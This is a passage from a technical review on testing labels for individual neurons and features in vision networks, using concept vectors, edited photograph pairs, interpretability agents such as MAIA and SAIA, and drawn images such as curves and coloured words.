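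Larger sets would still need a baseline. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of concept vectors falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used to compute them. Doubling N roughly halves the variance but does not remove a confound shared by the whole collection.

The negative examples also complicate the comparison. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that a vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of these images, which lack the concept. Because Astolfi and colleagues subtracted the same negatives from both sets, the real and generated vectors can agree partly because both point away from those negatives. If the means of the photographs, the generated images and the negatives were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, so the two vectors would meet at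 60 degrees and have a similarity of 0.5, even if the photographs and generated images had nothing particular in common. The scores for "fin" show that the lowest possible similarity is well below 0.5 for at least some concepts. Comparing mismatched pairs, such as the real vector for "fin" and the generated vector for "newspaper", would show how much agreement comes from the negatives alone.

Shared negatives can also lower the similarity. If they are photographs, the generated vector also includes whatever distinguishes generated images from photographs. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) reports that images from even recent, high-quality generators differ subtly from photographs. This could explain a similarity of 0.55 by itself only if the part of the vector that represents the generated look were about 1.5 times as long as the part that represents the concept. Generated negatives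 would remove the shared look, as matched controls do in a label test. For each concept, Astolfi and colleagues could use the images they already generated for the other 40 as negatives.

### From concept vectors to single neurons

Two vectors can have a low similarity even if the neuron that responds most to a concept responds identically to real and generated images. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and both real and generated images of a concept raise one neuron's mean activation by 5. They change each of the other 99 by 0.5, with unrelated patterns of increases and decreases for the two sets. The vectors then have a similarity of only about 0.5.

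Conversely, the similarity can be high even when one neuron responds differently to the two kinds of image. If a concept changes two neurons by (10, 1) in photographs and by (10, 0) in generated images, the similarity is 0.995, yet a researcher who tests the second neuron will find a response only with photographs. The figures for the 41 concepts therefore cannot be used to correct CoSy scores, and they do not conflict with Kopf and colleagues' finding that output neurons respond similarly to real and generated images of their own class.

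The importance scores carry over even less, because they also depend on how the later layers use a concept. A neuron can respond strongly to spots even if the network doesn't use spots to recognise dalmatians.

The lack of variety does carry over, since it is a property of the images, and so do the differences between generators. If a "chequered" neuron gets a low score with Flux images, the researcher should try another generator before rejecting the label. For a word like "fin", it is worth checking what the generators drew and testing a more specific label, such as "fish fin".

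Pairing each photograph with a generated image would make a comparison of single neurons more informative. Astolfi and colleagues' photographs and generated images share only the concept, whereas Sen Sarma and colleagues gave each photograph a generated counterpart with the same listed objects. But they used SDXL to generate images from prompts alone and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images from a prompt and the photograph, so differences between the two kinds of counterpart may come from the generator.

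Much of the neuron-level evidence could come from existing images, since Astolfi and colleagues have published their dataset. Each entry in their concept vectors corresponds to one neuron, so comparing the entries for real and generated images would show which neurons respond similarly to both.

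## Removing or swapping one thing in a photograph

An edited copy of a photograph can match the original much more closely than a generated image of the same scene, which still differs in many small ways. The test result is the neuron's activation on the original minus its activation on the copy, from which the concept has been removed. Both images have the same background, viewpoint and lighting, so whatever these add to the activation should cancel.

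### What cancels in the difference

Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 when an image shows a mug and by 1.5 when it shows a kitchen counter. A researcher uses an editing program to remove the mug from three photographs. In the third, the program also replaces the counter with a plain wall.

| Photograph | Original | Edited copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on a counter, mug removed | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
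| Mug on an office desk, mug removed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mug on a counter, mug and counter removed | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The first two pairs both give the correct effect of the mug, although the neuron's responses to the originals differ by 1.5. The third pair adds the effect of the counter and raises the average difference from 2 to 2.5. The same faulty edit would be more misleading for a neuron that responds only to counters. The differences would be 0, 0 and 1.5, and their average of 0.5 would look like a weak response to mugs.

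Pairs also make a test more precise. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1.5 across photographs, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 25 pairs measure the effect of the mug with a standard error of 0.1. A comparison of unrelated photographs with and without mugs would need 450 of each to be as precise.

The effect of an edit can depend on the setting. Removing a mug from a desk would not change the activation of the mug-on-counter neuron from the crossed design, so the photographs should show the concept in several settings. The original and the edited copy may also differ in style, because an image model has redrawn at least part of the copy. If the neuron responds to the look of generated images, its activation can change regardless of what the edit removed.

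### Covering part of a photograph

The simplest edit is to cover part of the picture with a patch. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used patches to test a common belief among researchers that feature visualizations, which are images optimised to activate a neuron, isolate what causes it to respond. Photographs seemed less informative because dog eyes, for example, usually appear together with dog faces.

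Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated neurons in InceptionV1, an ImageNet-trained network, and made two copies of each. They covered a 90 × 90 pixel patch of each copy with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants looked at nine reference images for the neuron and chose the copy they thought activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

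Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image, and each participant answered 18 main questions. The first two authors, who knew the task well, also answered the questions for every kind of image.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
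| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The optimised images helped people no more than ordinary photographs did. Neither helped much, since people without any references were already right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object, a rule that uses no information about the neuron, was right 63% of the time.

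The neurons could still have good labels despite these accuracies. Participants saw only images, and a written label might have helped them more. A square patch also rarely covers exactly the part of the picture that drives the neuron. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the activation.

A patch looks unnatural and could lower an activation wherever it is placed. Many later edits have the same problem, but Zimmermann and colleagues avoided it by comparing two copies with patches of the same size, so the effect was present in both.

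### MAIA's experiments

Image editors that follow written instructions can add or replace things in a photograph, while a patch can only hide them. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA, a program that can decide which changes to try. It is built around GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. MAIA investigates a neuron by writing short Python programs that call tools, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates new images, and InstructPix2Pix, which edits existing ones.

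One of MAIA's experiments added antelope horns to a horse. An investigation with an edit of this kind runs as follows:

1. MAIA usually starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that activate the neuron most, with the regions where it responds highlighted.
2. It proposes an explanation, for instance that the neuron responds to horns.
3. It writes a program that sends an image of a horse to the editor with an instruction to add antelope horns.
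4. The program runs the original and the edited image through the network and returns the neuron's activation on each.
5. MAIA compares the activations and records the result. It then either tests another idea or gives its final description and a short label.

It is hard to tell from photographs of antelopes whether a neuron responds to the horns or to the rest of the animal, because the two nearly always appear together. Adding horns to a horse separates them. If the horned horse activates the neuron more than the original horse does, horns raise the activation even without an antelope. The neuron might also respond to antelopes' bodies, which MAIA could test by removing the horns from an antelope.

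MAIA can also check whether a concept matters in different settings. In another experiment, it generated one picture of a pet in a bow tie and one of a child in a bow tie. This is a weaker test than an edit because the two pictures differ in much more than who wears the bow tie.

An agent that proposes an explanation may interpret the results as support for it. MAIA can therefore send the images to a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to the earlier experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and to avoid drawing conclusions from too few images. For example, if the editor also changes the horse's coat when it adds the horns, a single pair of images cannot show which change affected the neuron.

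### Testing MAIA's descriptions

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. They compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, the captioning method that did badly in CoSy. For a quarter of the neurons, human experts also wrote descriptions after running their own experiments with MAIA's tools.

The language model GPT-4 turned each description into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. For "intricate masks", the first group included a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the second included a red bus and a field of flowers. The descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts together gave 42 prompts per neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, images from its best-fitting prompts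 should activate the neuron strongly, and images from its worst-fitting prompts should hardly activate it.

MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three networks and often did about as well as the experts'. Unlike in CoSy, both sets of images were generated, so their general look could not favour either side. But a red bus is a poorly matched control for a Venetian mask. A neuron that responds to faces or carved wood could pass this test as a mask neuron, even though MAIA has the tools to rule out those explanations.

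Because the descriptions share a pool of prompts, the test also measures them only against each other. A vague label can benefit from good prompts that came from another description, and if all three descriptions miss what the neuron responds to, the highest-scoring one is still wrong. MAIA did worse in the later study with online workers, where its labels scored below those of CLIP-Dissect, which does no experiments.

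Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also made artificial neurons and chose what triggers each one. Each artificial neuron combines two existing models that find and outline whatever a text describes. The models are given the neuron's trigger as text, and the neuron's activation is the estimated probability that the image contains that trigger. The triggers came from a collection of 60,000 human descriptions of real neurons, and there were three types of artificial neuron, of increasing complexity. MAIA's descriptions of the artificial neurons also predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'.

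Artificial neurons are a useful check because a researcher can compare a description with the neuron's written trigger. They are easier to describe than many real neurons, though, because someone has already put their triggers into words, while a real neuron may respond to a texture or a type of lighting that has no obvious name. The models inside an artificial neuron also make mistakes, so its behaviour can differ from its written trigger.

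### SAIA's second look

SAIA, the agent from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, builds on MAIA's design and also tests its own conclusion. It looks for visual attributes that change a model's score for a named object, so it usually studies a model's output rather than a hidden neuron.

In one investigation, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more strongly in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote prompts for two sets of images, both showing teddy bears but only one showing educational settings. These sets were much better matched than masks and buses because both contained the object and came from the same generator. Images of a child playing directly with the bear scored highest, so SAIA tested this new idea in another round of experiments. SAIA can repeat the process up to ten times but usually stops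 after two to four rounds.

SAIA's developers tested it on 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the bird is not on a beach. The main measure was how often a model's scores matched SAIA's description on generated images, ten that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. SAIA did better than a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and better than the best of ten separate runs of that agent.

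This measure favours SAIA to some extent, because SAIA's self-check is nearly the same test. LINE has a similar advantage in CoSy. SAIA still did modestly better in a comparison that used no images. GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependence, and when the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Ten further models each depended on two conditions. Five gave a high score only when both were met, for example when a bench was wooden and stood on a beach. SAIA found both conditions in 80% of these cases. The other five gave a high score when at least one condition was met, and SAIA found both in 20% of those cases. The MAIA-style agent never found both conditions in either group.

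The low figure for the second group illustrates a general weakness of removal tests. Suppose a detector gives a high score to any bench that is wooden or on a beach. If an editor turns a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one, the score stays high because the beach is still there. A researcher might wrongly conclude that wood doesn't matter. Making the same edit to a wooden bench in a park would reveal the effect, and so would changing both the material and the setting.

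SAIA also found plausible dependencies in widely used models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. SAIA had more trouble with deliberately unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector scoring aprons higher when men wear them, probably because the language model behind SAIA tests common associations before rare ones.

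### Naming features in AnyBottle

MAIA's procedure requires many experiments for a large network, since each neuron needs its own series. *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, starts with 8,192 features and, before naming any, discards those that a classifier doesn't need for its task. The average number kept ranged from 34 for an easy set of ten ImageNet classes to 447 for images of skin lesions.

AnyBottle names the remaining features with OpenMAIA (2025), an open-source version of MAIA that replaces GPT-4V with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and uses two versions of FLUX to generate and edit images. The instructions require the agent to find out whether the feature depends on shape, texture, colour, one part of an object or the surroundings. It can recolour a photograph, blur the texture while keeping the outline, or crop the image to a single part. The agent must also state how confident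 it is and whether its experiments confirmed the label.

But to save space, the agent starts from a written summary of the four images that activate the feature most, not from the photographs themselves. If the summary omits a detail, that detail may never become part of a hypothesis. The instructions also ask the agent to use very few generated images.

One label, "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", was doubtful because the feature also responded to several images in which the handle more plausibly belonged to a chainsaw. "Handle on a machine" might describe it better. To choose between the two labels, the agent could replace the nozzle in a photograph with a different handle and see whether the activation falls. Removing the nozzle would not be enough, because the activation should fall if either label is right. AnyBottle recommends that people review the labels and leaves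 a systematic check of their accuracy to future work.

### Removing volcanoes and steam trains

Zaigrajew and colleagues used edited pairs to check labels that LINE had already chosen. They took photographs from Places365 that strongly activated a neuron near the end of a ResNet50. They then gave the editor Qwen-Image-Edit the instruction "Remove the [label] from the image".

Removing a volcano lowered the activation of neuron 1564 to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for neuron 549. Removing or altering a barometer also reduced the activation of a third neuron. These large effects come from photographs, so they do not depend on how SDXL renders a volcano.

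However, they don't prove that the labels are specific enough. A volcano is also a mountain, and it may take up much of the picture. A neuron that responds to all mountains would lose its activation in the same way. Swapping the volcano for an ordinary mountain of the same size would test whether the neuron responds specifically to volcanoes, and swapping the steam train for an electric one would do the same for steam trains.

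Zaigrajew and colleagues report other failed edits. The editor did not properly remove the labelled object from two photographs for neuron 168 and one for neuron 1099. For neuron 489, it sometimes altered unrelated parts of the scene. Most of the edits for this neuron worked, but the activation rose in one of six photographs. The edited copy also sometimes had a different resolution from the original. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that this alone can lower activations, an effect they noticed when they edited more images. They did not report an average drop over many neurons, so the volcano and steam train examples do not show how often LINE's labels are right.

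Choosing photographs with high activations also makes some drop in activation likely after almost any edit. Part of a high activation may come from small details that happen to activate the neuron strongly. If the editor redraws those details, the activation will tend to fall even when the label is wrong.

### Checking an edit

A person or an object detector should first check that the concept is gone from the edited copy. The check should also cover traces such as a mug's shadow or its reflection in a window, because a neuron may respond to them. If part of the concept remains, a small drop in activation is weak evidence about whether the label is correct.

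The rest of the picture should be unchanged. Subtracting one image from the other, pixel by pixel, shows which parts the edit changed. If the editing tool has altered distant parts of the scene, the researcher can paste only the edited region into the original photograph, so that everything outside that region is identical. The two images should also have the same resolution and file format. Some side effects are harder to avoid. When Astolfi and colleagues asked for the sphere to be removed from pictures of golf balls, they risked losing the ball itself.

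The person checking the edits should do so before seeing the activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that when an edit fails to lower the activation, either the label or the edit may be at fault. A researcher who believes the label will be tempted to blame the edit and discard the pair. If enough pairs are discarded this way, a wrong label can appear to pass the test.

Finally, the researcher needs an equally large edit that has nothing to do with the label. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a photograph of a mug and a similarly sized bowl. Removing the mug lowers it to 1.2, and removing the bowl lowers it to 4.4. The drop of 0.6 after removing the bowl is an estimate of the effect of editing itself, so about 3.2 of the 3.8 drop after removing the mug is due to the mug. If removing the bowl had lowered the activation to 1.5, the neuron might respond to any crockery, or the editor might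 have disturbed something else that matters. The drop after removing the mug would then be poor evidence for the label "mug".

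## Drawn images in which every factor is known

A drawing program builds each image from a list of settings, so a researcher can change one setting, rerun the program and get an otherwise identical image. This avoids the side effects of image editors.

The program can also make factors independent across a set of images. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for triangles and 0 for other shapes. If a set shows triangles, squares and circles in red, blue and green equally often, the label "red" has an AUC of 0.5, with ties counted as half. If the red squares and red circles are missing, every red image shows a triangle but only a third of the others do, and the AUC rises to 0.83. Photograph collections and generated images can both have gaps like this, but a drawing program can produce every combination of shape and color.

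### Red triangles in the Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on each of three versions of Elements, two of which deliberately left out some combinations of colour, shape and texture. In the first version, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red, and in the third, only triangles were red and every triangle was red. The concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

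Even the small association produced a misleading explanation. In the second network, TCAV gave "red" a high importance for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not rely on red, and the high score probably came from the overlap between the two vectors. In a network trained on photographs, this overlap would be much harder to tell from real reliance on colour, because nobody sets the rules that define the classes.

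Some associations remain even in balanced images. An object in Elements can have only one colour, and the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also represented "not blue and not green".

Drawing is also fast. Elements draws an image in 0.004 seconds, while CLEVR, a program that renders three-dimensional shapes, takes about 4 seconds and CoSy's generator takes about 5. Even a crossed design with several extra factors takes only seconds to draw.

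### Eight pairs of drawn features

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) checked their method on drawn images inspired by Elements. The method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), estimates how much each of thousands of words matters to a model that answers questions about images. VCR works with concept vectors, so the check provides no direct evidence about single neurons, but it shows how much can remain uncertain even when a program sets every factor.

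The program drew eight pairs of features.

| Pair | What the program drew | Did VCR's scores follow the measured effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | A coloured rectangle | Yes |
| Square or circle | A shape 60 pixels across | Yes |
| Horizontal or vertical | A bar | Yes |
| One or many | One ellipse 50 pixels across, or 6 to 10 of 18 to 20 pixels | Yes |
| Empty or filled | An ellipse, in outline or solid | Yes, under the names "loops" and "spots" |
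| Striped or solid | A rectangle, with vertical stripes or one colour | Yes, under the names "bars" and "cube" |
| Left or right | An ellipse in one half of the image | No |
| Top or bottom | An ellipse in one half of the image | No |

For each pair, Janizek and colleagues made training sets of 400 images, half labeled "positive" and half "negative". They set the correlation between the first feature and the positive class to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave the second feature the opposite correlation. At a correlation of 1, every positive image has the first feature and no negative image does. They then fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo-4B on each set, so that the resulting models would rely on the features to different degrees.

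The test of how much the model relied on a feature used 200 new images, 50 for each combination of the two features being present or absent. The measured effect is the model's average probability of answering "positive" on images with the feature minus the average on images without it, the same subtraction as in the crossed design.

VCR predicts this effect in three steps:

1. A version of CLIP scores how well each of 10,000 English words fits each image.
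2. For each word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the model's activations. The regression weights form the word's concept vector.
3. VCR calculates how much a small step along the vector would raise the model's score for "positive", averaged over the images.

Across all 800 comparisons, the predictions correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six pairs, but it was not significantly positive for either of the two pairs about position.

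A second experiment made the test images misleading. During training, one feature identified the positive class perfectly, while the other appeared in 10% of positive images and 90% of negative ones. In the test images, the second feature appeared in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones. VCR still gave it a negative importance 92% of the time. A simpler method, which only correlates CLIP's scores with the model's answers, did so 18% of the time. However, Janizek and colleagues counted a negative sign as correct because of how they built the training set. The first feature was enough to separate the classes, so some of the models may have largely ignored the second.

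### "Cube" instead of "solid"

Janizek and colleagues expected VCR to find the words "empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid", but none of these was significant for its pair. They instead used words they found among the highest-ranked, which were "loops" and "spots" for the ellipses and "bars" and "cube" for the rectangles. The good results for these two pairs are therefore weaker evidence than those for the four pairs whose expected words worked, because the researchers chose the replacements after seeing their scores.

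"Loops" and "bars" are reasonable descriptions of empty ellipses and vertical stripes. "Cube" is stranger, because it names a shape and both kinds of image in that set show a rectangle. Janizek and colleagues think the word comes from the rectangles. If CLIP scores a plain rectangle as more cube-like than a striped one, "cube" separates the two groups as "solid" should.

These images could not show which word is better because the shape, though known, never varied. Adding solid circles and striped squares would help. A model that relies on solid colour should treat the solid circles like the solid rectangles, while one that relies on cube-like shapes should not. Horizontal or wavy stripes would also help to choose between "striped" and "bars". Testing each new candidate word may require someone to think of another factor to vary.

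The same problem affects "many", because the ellipses in the groups are always much smaller than the single ellipse. A model that seems to respond to "many" may be responding to "small". Testing it on an image of one small ellipse would help distinguish the two possibilities.

A researcher testing a neuron does not need CLIP, because the program that draws the images records which ones have stripes. This removes one source of error, but the researcher still has to put the result into words. If a neuron responds to the striped rectangles and not to the solid ones, "striped", "bars" and "vertical lines" could all describe the result.

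Names can also mislead when the images are photographs. In photographs of skin lesions, VCR ranked "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) among the words that most raised a model's rating of malignancy. The photographs that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. Janizek and colleagues tested the effect of the markings directly, without relying on a name for them, by drawing four purple dots on generated pictures of healthy skin. The dots affected the model's rating in the situations VCR had predicted.

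### Curves at every angle

Drawn images have also been used to study single neurons, most thoroughly in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). The paper examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each seemed to respond to curves at a different angle. For one of these neurons, number 379, many of the most activating photographs showed clocks, so "clock" was a possible label. A drawn curve has no clock hands or numbers, so a strong response to it cannot depend on them.

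Their program varied the angle and curvature of a single curve, and they plotted the neuron's activation for every combination. The best drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The response weakened as the curve rotated away from the preferred angle, but changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

The neuron also responded somewhat to straight edges, so it might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated the neuron when one of the lines followed the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the strongest response increased at each stage, which supports the explanation that the neuron detects curves rather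 than angles.

The plots also showed that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Using one image per setting is therefore risky, even though the program controls the image exactly. Averaging over several drawings that differ slightly in position or line width is safer.

Drawn curves can't show what else activates the neuron. To find out, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The group estimated that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation on photographs, and attributed much of the rest to faint curves missed in the sorting.

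In the next layer, neuron 406 responded to drawn curves that faced upward and, less clearly, to curves at two other angles. This pattern was confusing until photographs showed that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. No one would have thought of this label from drawings of flat curves alone.

Later studies used the same kind of drawing on other units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found learned features that respond to curves at angles the neurons don't cover. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a single feature, made of several directions, that responds to curves at all angles and represents each angle as a position within the feature. A label such as "curve facing up" may therefore describe one part of a continuous feature. Following *Curve Detectors*, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual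 replacement model* (2025) uses drawn curves to find similar features in vision transformers.

Another type of early neuron responds to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. In photographs, the two patterns often meet at the edge of an object, so "object boundary" would seem a good label. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes drawings of the two patterns, which can be used to test the neuron without showing an object.

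### The colour red and the word "red"

Colours are also easy to draw. Photographs are a poor way to test whether a neuron responds to a colour or to its written name, because a photograph of a tin of red paint, for example, may show both the colour and the word "red". CLIP can recognise written words, so a neuron that responds to the tin might be responding to either.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, separated colours from their written names by drawing each of 11 colour names in the 10 other colours, on backgrounds of the 9 remaining colours, with 500 images per combination. No image contains, for example, both the word "red" and the colour red. They checked which images most activated each neuron in CLIP. Some neurons responded to a colour wherever it appeared, others to one colour's written name in any colour, and others to any word at all. A few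 responded to both a colour and its name. Neurons for written colour names became more common in deeper layers.

This design cannot reveal a neuron that responds only when the colour and the word appear together, because it leaves out that combination. Arias and colleagues had good reason to leave it out, since they also wanted to test whether CLIP answers with the letters' colour or the written word. On coloured backgrounds, its answer matched the written word 59.5% of the time and the letters' colour only 2.35%.

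### How far drawings are from photographs

The main drawback of drawn images is that they look nothing like the photographs most vision models learned from. OpenFlamingo was fine-tuned on drawings before the test, but an ordinary network has had no such training.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) compares AlexNet's responses to 362 white shapes on black backgrounds, taken from experiments on area V4 of the macaque brain, with its responses to the same number of ImageNet photographs. In the convolutional layers, the range of activations was about as wide for the shapes as for the photographs, or wider, but in the last three layers it was only a third to a half as wide.

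They also picked the ten neurons in each layer whose responses were most like those of V4 neurons, and divided each neuron's highest activation on a photograph by its highest on a shape. The ratio averaged about 2 in the second to fourth layers, 4 to 5 in the sixth and seventh, and more than 8 in the last. Photographs had more chances to produce a high activation, because there were 50,000 of them and only 362 shapes, but this was true in every layer and does not explain why the ratio grew.

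Drawings can also suggest the wrong label in early layers. Neuron 113 in the second layer seemed to respond to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and a model based on this idea predicted its responses well, with a correlation of 0.78. The photographs that activated it most contained lines at one angle, including lines in textures. The pointed shapes had long edges at that angle, so the point and the lines were confounded. The drawings also gave reason to doubt that label, because when Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the neuron still responded strongly but no longer preferred the same shapes.

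More realistic drawings can extend the method somewhat. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, with the sun at set positions that no prompt could specify as exactly. In DINOv3, a recent vision model, they found one feature that followed the amount of light on the object and another that followed its shadow, whichever object they rendered. They picked these features by how well each tracked the lighting in the same renders, so new objects would be a stricter test.

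However, someone has to build a model of every object, and few labels can be reduced to a handful of settings. Drawn images therefore work best for neurons that respond to edges, curves, simple textures and colours. Most of these neurons are in early layers, where Kopf and colleagues found that labels generally score lower with generated images. A prompt for "diagonal lines" may produce a staircase or a striped shirt, while a program can draw only the lines and rotate them one degree at a time.

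For other neurons, a researcher can first check whether drawings activate them enough to be used as tests. Arias and colleagues set aside any neuron whose highest activation on their drawn words was less than half its highest on ImageNet photographs. By that rule, the average neuron that Pospisil and colleagues picked from the second to fourth layers of AlexNet would be borderline, and most of those from the last three layers would fail. A neuron that fails may still respond strongly to photographs of the same concept, so failing shows only that the drawings are unsuitable for testing it.
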